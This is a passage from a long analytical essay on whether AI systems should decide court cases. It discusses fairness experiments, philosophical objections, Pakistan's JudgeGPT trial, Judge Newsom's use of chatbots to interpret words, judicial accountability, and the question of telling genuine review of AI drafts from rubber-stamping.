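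But the court also limited how judges may use such scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender could safely live in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges that the tool's formula is secret, that it uses group data, that there are concerns about racial disparities, and that it lacks a validation study for Wisconsin's own population.

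These limits are hard to enforce. Deciding that someone can't live safely in the community is very close to deciding to imprison him, and a judge who has seen the words "high risk" can't easily say what he would have done without them. The trial judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence anyway, but nobody could check that claim.

The limits would also rule out replacing judges in sentencing, even with a much better tool. A validation study could remove one of the court's warnings, and disclosing the formula could remove another. But a judge would still be required to have reasons of his own, even if the score were never wrong.

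## Experiments on whether a hearing before an AI can be fair

Eric Loomis's complaints about his COMPAS score were mostly about procedure, not whether the score was right. People care about how a court treats them as well as who wins. If they think a hearing before a machine is unfair, that might be a reason to keep human judges even when a machine decides equally well. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans think so.

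### John Smith loses three cases

In September 2020, the researchers recruited 1,710 people who matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each person read one story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one, John asks an arbitrator for a refund on a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he has pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of a bank teller who died of a heart attack while he was robbing her, and he asks for a light sentence. John always loses, and in the manslaughter story he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years.

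The researchers randomly varied three details. The decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, and the stories described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. If he had one before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision was also either easy to follow, because it came from a flowchart that anyone could retrace, or too complex to explain simply. (Being able to retrace a decision in this way is different from receiving written reasons for it.)

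Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, averaging 0.47 points lower for the algorithm than for the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an understandable decision by 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the differences between these gaps are small and could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that people object more to a machine when liberty is at stake, though it could have missed a modest effect.

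A hearing had seemed to help the human decision-maker more than the algorithm, so in March 2021 the researchers tested this by repeating the bail story with 5,086 people. The algorithm's ratings were 0.58 lower than the human's. A hearing added 0.36 for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, but the difference between these gains was again not statistically significant. The table shows approximate average ratings from this larger experiment, calculated from the reported effects by assuming that the effects of a hearing and an understandable decision add together.

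| Who decided on bail | Neither | Hearing only | Understandable decision only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Algorithm | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision scored as well as a human who did neither. Either feature alone closed about half of the gap between an algorithm and a human that both lacked these features. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and point out that many human proceedings lack a hearing or a clear explanation. But when both decision-makers offered both features, the human still scored about 0.7 points higher. Offsetting therefore works only if the machine offers something the human court does not, and a legislature could instead pay for better human hearings.

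The researchers also estimated how much of the gap each belief explained. They attributed 29% to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy, 27% to doubts about its thoroughness, 12% to doubts that it understood John's perspective, and only 2% to beliefs about his chance to speak. They infer that the gap could shrink or even reverse if people came to see machines as more accurate. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. For example, someone who simply dislikes machines may rate them low on both accuracy and fairness. The stories had also said that the algorithm was very accurate, so telling people this is apparently not enough to convince them.

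### Have attitudes changed since 2020?

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments, with 7,651 participants in total, in which people again rated machine decisions as less fair than human ones in sentencing, bail and arbitration. The overall gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 264 people.

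The gap varies by race. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the first project, reports a significantly smaller gap among Black participants than among white ones. A 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), also found more approval of AI judges among racial and ethnic minorities, although people generally preferred human judges. Perhaps these groups expect less fairness from human judges, but the results don't establish the reason.

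Surveys also show mild distrust. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said it was unacceptable to use algorithms to assess people up for parole, and 42% said it was acceptable. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), people rated the fairness of AI recommendations at 2.92 out of 5. They were slightly more positive about using AI for legal advice or mediation, rating their agreement that its benefits outweigh its risks at about 3.3 on average.

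People still prefer human judges after years of everyday experience with chatbots. The studies can't show how that preference has changed over time, because they used different questions and participants. Repeating the 2020 stories word for word would show whether it has weakened.

### What a survey can and cannot support

Critics might conclude from these results that people would feel unfairly treated by an AI judge, that they would actually be unfairly treated, and that a court people distrust could not do its work. The evidence for each of these conclusions is very different.

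Surveys are reasonable evidence about feelings, but the participants in these experiments were onlookers who had no refund or prison term at stake. A real defendant might resent an AI judge far more than someone reading about John does, or might care only about the length of the sentence.

A court can treat people unfairly even if the public thinks it is fair. Suppose a court's software secretly added a year to the sentence of every left-handed defendant. Those defendants would suffer an injustice even if everyone surveyed rated the court as fair. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem in their 2022 paper, warning that a court could hold long hearings that never change the result, or give soothing explanations that are untrue. They still think public opinion gives courts one reason to prefer human judges, though not a decisive one. That is reasonable, since people's wishes about how they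 are judged deserve some weight.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with AI assistance. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, explanations increased confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when people learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Fewer appeals save everyone trouble when the rulings are right, but a reassuring explanation of a wrong ruling may persuade people to give up appeals that they would have won.

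Researchers would have to examine what a court does to find out whether it is fair. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises the problem that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who don't, which no opinion poll would detect. There is little evidence on such questions so far. Holli Sargeant's 2026 review of AI in British justice found that evaluations had not focused enough on fairness and the experience of users, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*.

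The claim that a distrusted court can't do its work is about how people behave. Tom Tyler and other legal psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that AI judges might lead to less compliance. This is plausible, but their participants had no order to obey, and nobody knows how much a half-point difference on a fairness scale would affect whether people pay their debts. A court could find out whether compliance falls by randomly assigning some small claims to an AI, with a right of appeal to a person, and counting how many losing parties pay without enforcement. Even if fewer paid, the objection would depend on the AI's reputation, which might be worse or better than its performance.

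### The right to be heard

Participants did not treat a hearing before a machine as pointless, but they may have been wrong. Lon Fuller, who wrote the story of the cave explorers, thought courts are distinctive because they let the people affected present evidence and reasoned arguments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. These ideas support the following objection.

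1. A court should not bind people without hearing them.
2. Hearing people means taking in what they say.
3. Taking in what people say requires understanding it, and an AI only processes it.
4. So someone who speaks to an AI judge has not been heard.

The argument depends on what "taking in" means. It could mean that a good argument changes the ruling and a bad one doesn't, which is a standard that better performance could meet and a court could check. If the tenant from the deposit dispute produces a dated photograph of the threadbare carpet, the court can run her case with and without the photograph and see whether the ruling changes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which irrelevant, ungrammatical text cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75% to 7%. Those programs could not have given anyone a hearing, but the experiment is weak evidence about current models,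 since GPT-5 ignored the irrelevant details in all 200 of its choice-of-law rulings.

"Taking in" could also mean that somebody understands what the tenant says and why she is upset. Correct rulings would not prove that anyone had understood her, so on this reading the objection does not depend on the AI's performance. It fits some of what psychologists know about hearings. People value the chance to speak even when it has little influence on the decision, but they need to feel that their participation isn't a sham. A tenant who believes that nobody has understood her may feel that hers was, however carefully the AI has weighed her evidence.

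The experiments can't show whether she would. Participants were told that the algorithm assessed John's emotions, and some may have imagined a machine that understood him. In a better test, researchers would tell one group that the machine understands nothing and check whether a hearing still raised the ratings. Even that would only show what people value, not whether they are entitled to a judge who understands them. That is a moral question, and it is harder to answer yes for a tenant who only wants her $1,500 than for a defendant who wants the court to know why he did what he did.

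### Finding facts from witnesses

Some legal scholars go further and argue that an AI without understanding can't establish facts from live witnesses, which is an essential part of a judge's job.

1. A judge who hears witnesses has to question them, work out what they mean and interpret their tone and behaviour.
2. This requires social abilities, including a real understanding of language and emotion.
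3. AI imitates these abilities by finding patterns in words, voices and faces. The difference is one of kind, so better technology won't remove it.
4. So an AI can't find facts from witnesses as a judge must.

Experiments can test some aspects of whether a hearing before an AI is fair. A system may mishear an accent, miss a contradiction between two answers or fail to ask the obvious next question, but better performance would remove these faults. If a machine repeatedly beat judges on questions of fact in Volokh's contest, it would be hard to argue that finding the truth requires human social abilities.

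Those abilities also don't guarantee success. The Gradient's *Can AI Let Justice Be Done?* gives the example of a witness who is truthful but mistaken. He has nothing to hide, so his manner would reveal little to a perceptive judge or a machine that analyses faces. Asking how far away he was standing and comparing his answer with the other evidence would help more.

There is little direct evidence of how well LLMs decide cases. In a mock trial at the UNC School of Law (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors in a fictional robbery case based on a real one. All three voted to acquit, although the judge in the real case had convicted the defendant. The result doesn't show whether the chatbots or the judge reached the right verdict.

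If a machine passed such tests, the scholars could still say that it had only arrived at the facts and had not established them as a judge should. But they would then give up the claim that AI can't do the job well, and their objection would become another version of the argument from the right to be heard.

### Judges who could be judged

A human judge may understand a defendant, and could also end up in the defendant's position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments based on machines' mistakes to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for one that would not. Their argument can be reconstructed as follows.

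1. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment in the same way.
2. This makes judgment a form of self-rule, because those who judge know that they could have been in the other person's place.
3. An AI can't be a defendant or suffer a punishment.
4. So an AI judge violates democratic equality, even if it decides better than a person.

Their main example is the criminal jury, made up of ordinary citizens who might one day face a jury themselves. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

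One objection is that judges rarely stand in a defendant's place. A well-paid judge with a permanent home is unlikely to face eviction or a charge of sleeping in a park. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the law still applies to her, and that a person can be open to judgment without being likely to face it. That answer saves the first premise but weakens the second, because a judge who is safe from eviction in practice may feel no closer to a tenant facing it than a machine would. Some respected courts don't meet even the formal requirement. The judges who heard Perišić's appeal came from outside the former Yugoslavia, and their tribunal was not realistically going to try them for crimes in the wars there.

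Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that role reversal may be necessary only when humans judge, since AI judges might achieve its purposes in other ways. One purpose might be to stop officials from imposing burdens they will never bear. A machine has no interest in sparing itself, and the legislators who adopted it would have to live under its rulings. If the legislators exempted themselves, citizens could object.

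This protects equality between citizens, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of looking at a defendant and thinking "that could have been me". In a later article, Brennan-Marquez argues that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". A program could shorten sentences for people who deserve leniency. If mercy is something one vulnerable person shows another, no program could show it, but many convicted people don't receive it from human judges either. The argument is therefore strongest for jurors and weakest for professional judges, who are the ones AI would replace.

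### Guilt and the community

In *Mercy*, a 2026 science-fiction film, an AI judge gives a man accused of murder 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, uses the film in *AI is showing up in court cases*, an article for The Conversation, to argue that a score is the wrong kind of answer to whether the state should punish someone. Her argument is about who may decide that a person is guilty.

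1. A guilty verdict allows the state to punish, so it is a moral judgment as well as a finding of fact.
2. Those who make it must be able to feel the weight of possibly harming an innocent person, and must take responsibility for the decision.
3. Jurors can do this because they live among the people whom the crime and the verdict affect, and can imagine being in the defendant's position.
4. An AI predicts outcomes from past patterns, and has neither these relationships nor any ability to bear responsibility.
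5. So an AI can't legitimately decide guilt, even if its verdicts are accurate.

Chakravarti writes about judgment and accountability, but the same argument applies to moral blame. On this view, a verdict condemns a person on behalf of a community, and only its members can do that.

The first premise is well supported. *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* (Lee, 2018) gives examples of questions that combine fact and morality, such as whether a defendant acted cruelly or reasonably feared for his life. It is less clear that these questions need someone with ties to the defendant or the victim. Courts normally keep close friends and relatives of either off the jury because close ties can distort judgment, so the relevant tie must be looser, such as living under the same laws. But people with only a loose tie are probably more likely to misjudge a defendant from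 an unfamiliar part of the community.

Chakravarti also contrasts the amount of uncertainty, which an AI can calculate, with its quality. Jurors have to decide whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak to convict. A better system could partly address this by reporting, for example, that a key witness never explained how she recognised the robber, which is more useful than a score of 92%. However, the system still would not worry about whether the verdict was right.

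It is hard to say whether defendants should want someone to lose sleep over their verdict. Worry can make jurors more careful, but if a machine convicted fewer innocent people, the people it spared would gain much more from its accuracy than from a juror's distress. Chakravarti also quotes the legal historian James Whitman, who thinks that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by letting all twelve share the responsibility. If he is right, her example partly weakens her case, because the jury system protects jurors from some of the burden that is supposed to justify it.

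The remaining argument is that punishment should be imposed openly by other people, who can be asked to defend it. Making an AI more accurate would not meet this objection. But the argument is about crime, so it has little bearing on whether an AI may decide who pays for a camera. It also leaves out defendants like Loomis who plead guilty, since no jury considers their guilt.

### A quick hearing or a long wait

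All of these objections compare an AI judge with a human judge who listens and has time to think. Many people never get such a judge. The Utah defendants had their bail set from paper files, and others get a few minutes in front of a busy judge or wait so long that they give up. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, writes that most claims in Britain's employment tribunals fail because claimants drop out of a slow and complex process, not because their claims lack merit. She favours legal technology as a remedy, so she has a reason to stress the problem, but workers who abandon good claims still don't get a hearing.

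For such a worker, a prompt hearing before an AI could show more respect than a long wait for a judge. She could explain what happened while witnesses still remember it, and she would get an answer. The bail experiment offers some support, since people rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision as highly as a human who did neither. But the experiment didn't include a wait, and nobody asked participants the more relevant question of whether they would choose a machine next week or a judge in two years.

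AI would also shorten the wait only where judges' time causes the delay. *The (electric) lamp*, a Solicitors Journal article in favour of AI juries, argues from the speed of computer chips that a machine could reach a verdict about seven times faster than people. It also reports that Crown Court trials in which the defendant pleaded not guilty took an average of 19.4 hours of hearing time in the third quarter of 2023. Much of a trial consists of people giving evidence, which would take just as long before a machine.

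The access-to-justice reply also raises a problem of equality. If courts used AI only for people who didn't have the money to wait for a human judge, richer litigants would keep human judges and poorer ones would get machines. Even if the two were equally accurate, poorer litigants could fairly ask why the state thought a machine was good enough for them but not for everyone. Letting each person choose between an early AI hearing and a later human one would help, as long as the wait for a human judge was short enough that poorer litigants could realistically choose it.

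Delay does most harm to people in jail awaiting trial, because they lose their liberty while they wait. This is a strong reason to give them a quick AI hearing, but the objections about guilt, mercy and being understood are also strongest in cases like theirs. An AI hearing that could only release them, with a person making every decision to keep them in jail, would avoid much of this conflict.

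## Judges who use AI but keep the final decision

An AI that could only release people would leave the harshest decisions to judges. Under a more common proposal, judges would make every decision and AI would help with the work. Whether this avoids most objections to AI judges depends on what the judge does before signing the order. It seems to avoid them because a person still considers the case, gives the reasons and signs.

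### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with Pakistan's judiciary on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check.

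The researchers randomly assigned about half of Pakistan's trial judges to three groups. The table shows how much more the first two groups used the tool than the third, which had no access to it.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| Access and general training | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General training, no access | 182 | – | – |

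The targeted training was six evening lectures on using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and on checking its answers for invented citations. The general course covered law and technology, including bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

Courts resolved more cases in districts where more judges had received both access to JudgeGPT and targeted training. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the median district, where about 20% of judges had received both, resolved 1,848 more cases a year as a result, or 6.3% of the average district's total. They calculate that JudgeGPT saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, because the courts would otherwise have needed more judges to do the same work.

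The direction of this result may well be right, but the exact percentage is less secure than the size of the trial suggests. The court statistics cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups had started their courses. The researchers therefore could not compare the three groups, and instead compared districts that had more early-trained judges with districts that had fewer. Judges volunteered for the trial, so the number in each district was not randomised, although the districts looked similar beforehand. If the trained judges produced the whole gain, each resolved about a third more cases in an average district, which is a lot for a tool they opened once or twice a week. The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share can't exceed 1.

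The researchers found no sign that quality fell. The rate of appeals dropped by less than 1%. But losing parties appealed only about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, so most mistakes would never show up in this measure. It is also too early to know how many decisions the higher courts will reverse.

The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with access and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample made the same choice as the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the difference between the two groups of judges was only marginally significant, and a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result.

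### What the judges asked for

Nearly 60% of the judges' prompts in the JudgeGPT chat logs asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what the text should say and wanted the tool to write, edit or format it. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging by asking the tool to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or draft an order with little guidance. One judge described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

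A fifth of the 212 prompts per trained judge is about 40. The logs don't show what the judges did with the answers. The judge in the brothers' case may have been testing a view they already held, or may have copied the answer into the judgment. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not generally use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but the trial did not measure whether judges accepted wrong advice.

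Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, cite research in which decision-makers, including judges, sometimes deferred to algorithms, sometimes resisted them and sometimes used them to confirm what they already thought. Training can probably reduce too much deference. In Pakistan, the targeted course led judges to ask AI for more summaries and improvements to their own text, and for fewer answers to open legal questions, where it is more likely to invent law.

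### Asking a chatbot what words mean

Unlike the Pakistani judges, Judge Newsom has published his conversations with AI. He is a textualist, who interprets a law or contract by the ordinary meaning of its words. His first experiment came in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. Branch (2024), writing for the court, explains that a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him against a claim that he had negligently installed a ground-level trampoline. His policy covered "landscaping". Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, suggesting that LLMs might help courts decide what such a word ordinarily means.

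Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided a few months later. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and his sentencing range was higher because the trial court found that he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude. Both answers described restraint by physical force, devices or barriers. When he asked Claude again, the wording changed slightly, which worried him. He then repeated the question many times with three models, and their answers shared the same core meaning.

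Newsom defends the method by arguing that LLMs learn from the language of ordinary people, take account of context and are free for anyone to use. He also argues that a judge who records the questions and answers has less room for manipulation than one who chooses among dictionaries. On the changes in wording, AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* reports his view that millions of people asked the same question would also give slightly different answers.

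Newsom thought that pointing a gun was not physical restraint, and the chatbots' answers supported that view. But his court had held in two earlier decisions that it could be. He followed those decisions rather than the chatbots and voted to uphold Deleon's longer sentence. He also called for the full court to overrule the two precedents.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that LLMs are not yet fit for this work. They re-examined examples that supporters had offered, including *Snell*, and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could change the answer, often enough to alter who would win. They also argue that a model could give the same definition every time without capturing how the relevant speakers use the word. Similarly, a huge survey of breakfast cereal eaters could give a very stable estimate of the sun's temperature,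 but it would measure only what those people believed. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford makes a similar criticism of Newsom, saying it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English", since companies train and tune these models to give certain kinds of answers.

Both objections depend largely on how well the models perform. Newsom began to test reliability by repeating his questions, but he did not vary the wording or the settings as thoroughly as his critics did. The second objection could weaken if models predicted the results of surveys of real people. Engel and McAdams tried this with the rule "no vehicles in the park", and one way of asking ChatGPT which objects count as vehicles produced answers close to the results of a human survey. Pruss and Allen reply that Engel and McAdams tried different prompts until they reproduced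 an answer they already had. A fairer test would fix the prompt first and then try it on words that nobody had yet surveyed.

Pruss and Allen's other arguments would survive even that test. Textualists usually look for what a reasonable reader would have understood. This reader is imaginary, so somebody has to decide how much the reader knows and which parts of the context matter, and those choices depend on values. Using an LLM moves some of these choices to the company that trained it and leaves others to the judge who writes the prompt. A judge could also try several models and quote the one whose answer she liked, as judges already do with dictionaries.

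They also argue that even a perfect poll of the public would not be a judgment. A judge who let the poll settle the case would breach her duty to decide it, just as if she had tossed a coin. They would therefore tolerate a judge asking what "vehicle" means and treating the answer as flawed evidence, but never asking whether a parent with a pushchair broke the rule. Newsom makes much the same distinction and stresses that no judge should apply an LLM's definition mechanically.

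The difference between asking an AI what a word means and asking it how to decide a case is smaller than either side suggests, because the meaning of a word can settle the case. Everyone agrees that Deleon never touched the cashier, so if "physically restrained" means that someone used tangible force, nothing remains to decide. Newsom stayed in charge because he treated the AI's answer as one consideration among several, and readers can check this because he printed the questions and the answers.

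### What a signature secures

According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Nevada judge Mari Parlade over how she handled his motions in a family case. He alleged that she had left the rulings entirely to AI, and argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act.

A federal court dismissed the suit on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes its reasoning. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. The court held that "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function", so it made no difference how Parlade had reached her rulings. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she used AI. Tom's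 Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court didn't decide whether a judge may delegate a ruling to AI.

The Fifth Circuit opinion by Jones (2026), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, shows another way to hold a judge to account. In February 2026, the appeals court reversed a trial judge who had struck down a Texas law against paid "vote harvesting". Jones noted in a footnote that the judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case on Texas election law. Jones wrote that it was uncertain whether he meant this case, but warned that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools".

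The reversal rested on ordinary legal grounds and would have been the same if the trial judge had not used AI. The warning about perception may lead judges to hide their use of AI to avoid trouble, and then nobody could check whether they kept control of their decisions.

### The argument from responsibility

People who want a human signature on every ruling usually have an argument like this in mind:

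1. A court order can take away a person's liberty or property by force.
2. Somebody must be answerable for each such order.
3. An AI can't be answerable, because it can't bear blame, suffer punishment or lose an office it values.
4. So a person must make each order.

This objection applies however well the AI performs, since an AI that never made a mistake would still have nothing to lose. But "answerable" has several meanings, and human judges are not answerable in every sense.

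Judges usually don't have to pay for the harm their decisions cause. The D.C. Circuit (2026) applied this rule to a claim over a judge's sentencing decisions. The rule exists so that judges can decide cases without fear of the losing party, which is a good reason for it. But it means that a wrongly jailed defendant usually can't collect damages from the judge who signed the decision. A law that made the AI's supplier pay for wrongful detention would do more to compensate him.

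Nor is a human author necessary for correcting mistakes. A higher court can reverse a bad ruling whoever or whatever wrote it.

Punishment is different because it needs a person. Judges' immunity covers only judicial acts, and the Institute for Justice describes a Michigan judge who lost it after he had a visiting student locked up for falling asleep and staged a fake trial. It may not cover crimes. All Rise News reports in *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds* that a magistrate judge declined to extend civil immunity to the prosecution of Hannah Dugan, a Wisconsin judge. A judge can also lose her job. A court can switch off an AI, which stops the mistakes but punishes nobody. That is enough if punishment is meant to deter corruption and laziness and the machine has neither, but not if it is meant to let a wronged person see somebody held to account.

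The best version of the argument is that a judge can say she made the decision, explain why, and be asked whether she considered the dated photograph. Her immunity does not remove this duty to explain, which is close to what Meliniotis means by a responsible person standing behind the result.

Even so, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the second premise requires someone to be answerable for each order but doesn't require that person to have made it. The committee that chose the English formula for paying debts by instalments can answer for every order the formula produces, and that seems enough for a debtor whose instalments follow from a published rule. It is not enough for a tenant who lost because a system rejected her account, since an official could tell her that the system is right 97% of the time but not why it was right about her. So the argument from responsibility is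 stronger when a decision depends on judgment about one person than when a rule fixes the result.

The objection about responsibility also counts against some human judges. A judge who signs whatever the machine drafts can't explain the ruling any better than the official who chose the system, and she may not have had a say in that choice. Her signature is supposed to ensure that someone is responsible for the ruling, but it hides the fact that she is taking the blame for a decision she never controlled.

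### Telling review from approval

A judge who signs AI drafts without checking them is hard to recognise from her record. If 98 of every 100 drafts are right, a careful judge will sign about 98 of them, and a careless one will sign all 100. Requiring judges to disagree more often would make things worse. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, five of 100 drafts are wrong, and a judge reverses ten at random to look independent. On average, she will correct 0.5 errors and introduce 9.5 new ones.

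A judge who signs AI drafts is reviewing them if she would notice a wrong one, and a court could test this. It could write drafts with serious errors for closed cases, so that no litigant is harmed, and mix them into her ordinary work. Catching only two of 20 planted errors would show that she isn't reviewing the drafts, but catching 18 would show that she is, even if she signs nearly every real one.

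To pass such a test, a judge needs several things.

- She needs the parties' own papers. An AI summary that leaves out the tenant's photograph will make a draft that ignores the photograph look sound.
- She needs time. Judges in the Pakistani trial decided over 100 cases a month, or about five every working day.
- She must be free to depart from the draft without a penalty for slowing down the court.
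- She must be able to explain, without reading from the draft, why the losing side's best argument failed.

Courts have some reason to settle for minimal human review, since even that closed the gap in perceived fairness in experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. A court could therefore gain the public's confidence with a review that catches almost no errors. Arbitrators face the same temptation when they sign an award that an AI drafted.

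A judge who reads the AI's proposal first may find it hard to think of the case in any other way, so her check is most independent if she decides before seeing it. But if she and the AI are equally accurate and her view always prevails, giving her the final decision doesn't make the court more accurate than the AI alone. For example, if each is right in 90% of two-outcome cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 18 of every 100 cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18), and the judge will be right in half of those. The court will then be right 90% of the time, as often as either would be alone.

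A court could still use the disagreements as a warning. If a second judge, also right 90% of the time, decided those 18 cases afresh, the court would be right in about 97% of all cases (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972). The real gain would be smaller, because people and models trained on people's writing tend to make some of the same mistakes. The court would also save no judicial time, since a person would still decide every case. This is a form of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's complaint that the more thorough human review is, the less human work the machine replaces.

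The Pakistani training suggested a quicker arrangement, in which the judge decides the case before the AI helps her write the decision. This keeps an AI draft from influencing her decision, but it weakens the safeguard that the Quebec court saw in having to write reasons. A judge could keep much of that safeguard if she wrote the deciding paragraph herself and had the AI write the history of the dispute.

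## A court system run entirely by machines

As long as judges have the final say, a country has hundreds or thousands of people deciding cases separately, whatever software they use. If machines replaced all of them, one program might decide every case. No country is close to this. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) quotes US Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction that human judges "will be around for a while". But the argument from equal performance applies to one class of cases at a time, and it sets no limit on how many classes machines could take over.

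### The same rulings from a different court

In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass assumes that a computer will one day reach the same conclusions as any existing legal process, and that it has proper legal authority. He then asks whether the system as a whole would still work as it did before.

His answer uses "behavioral equivalence", an idea from computer science. Two systems are behaviorally equivalent if a particular observer can't tell them apart. Suppose two programs add 47 and 85. The first adds the digits column by column, as children learn to, and finishes in three steps. The second repeatedly adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second until the second reaches zero, which takes 85 steps. Both give 132, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell the programs apart, but a programmer who monitors their speed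 can.

Blass argues that most writing on AI judges implicitly treats the legal system as the observer. In that system, a difference counts only if it could be grounds for an appeal, so a lot can change unnoticed. Appeal courts let a ruling stand if a mistake was harmless, meaning it didn't affect the result. By this standard, a court that made a dozen harmless mistakes in every trial would be equivalent to one that made none. A machine could also shift the pattern of rulings across thousands of cases while keeping each one within the range the law allows.

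Even if machines did the courts' job equally well, people outside the courts could notice a difference. Blass compares the legal system to a kidney, which a dialysis machine may replace as far as the blood is concerned, though the patient attached to it knows the difference. In 2020, for example, a member of the grand jury that considered the killing of Breonna Taylor publicly contradicted Kentucky's attorney general about the indictment process, which prompted protests. If an algorithm had assessed the evidence, there would have been no juror to speak out.

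Blass divides such effects into changes in the information that leaves the system, the process people go through, the reasoning and the outcomes. Since somebody will notice any change, he concludes that no replacement can be equivalent for everyone. This conclusion has limited force because, as Blass points out, even a new brand of coffee in the jurors' waiting room changes the system by the same standard. The concept helps to identify the effects of automation but not to judge which ones matter.

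### Practising on the judge

Even the outcomes might change, because people would bring different cases and argue them differently. Blass cites the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which Congress passed to make American sentences more uniform. He writes that it unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals rather than go to trial and face a sentence under the new guidelines.

In 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, the briefs and precedents from a Supreme Court case he had argued, and asked it the justices' questions. Many of its answers sounded plausible, according to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026). The model took the lawyer's role in that experiment. If the same model were also the judge, litigants and their lawyers could test arguments on it before it decided their case.

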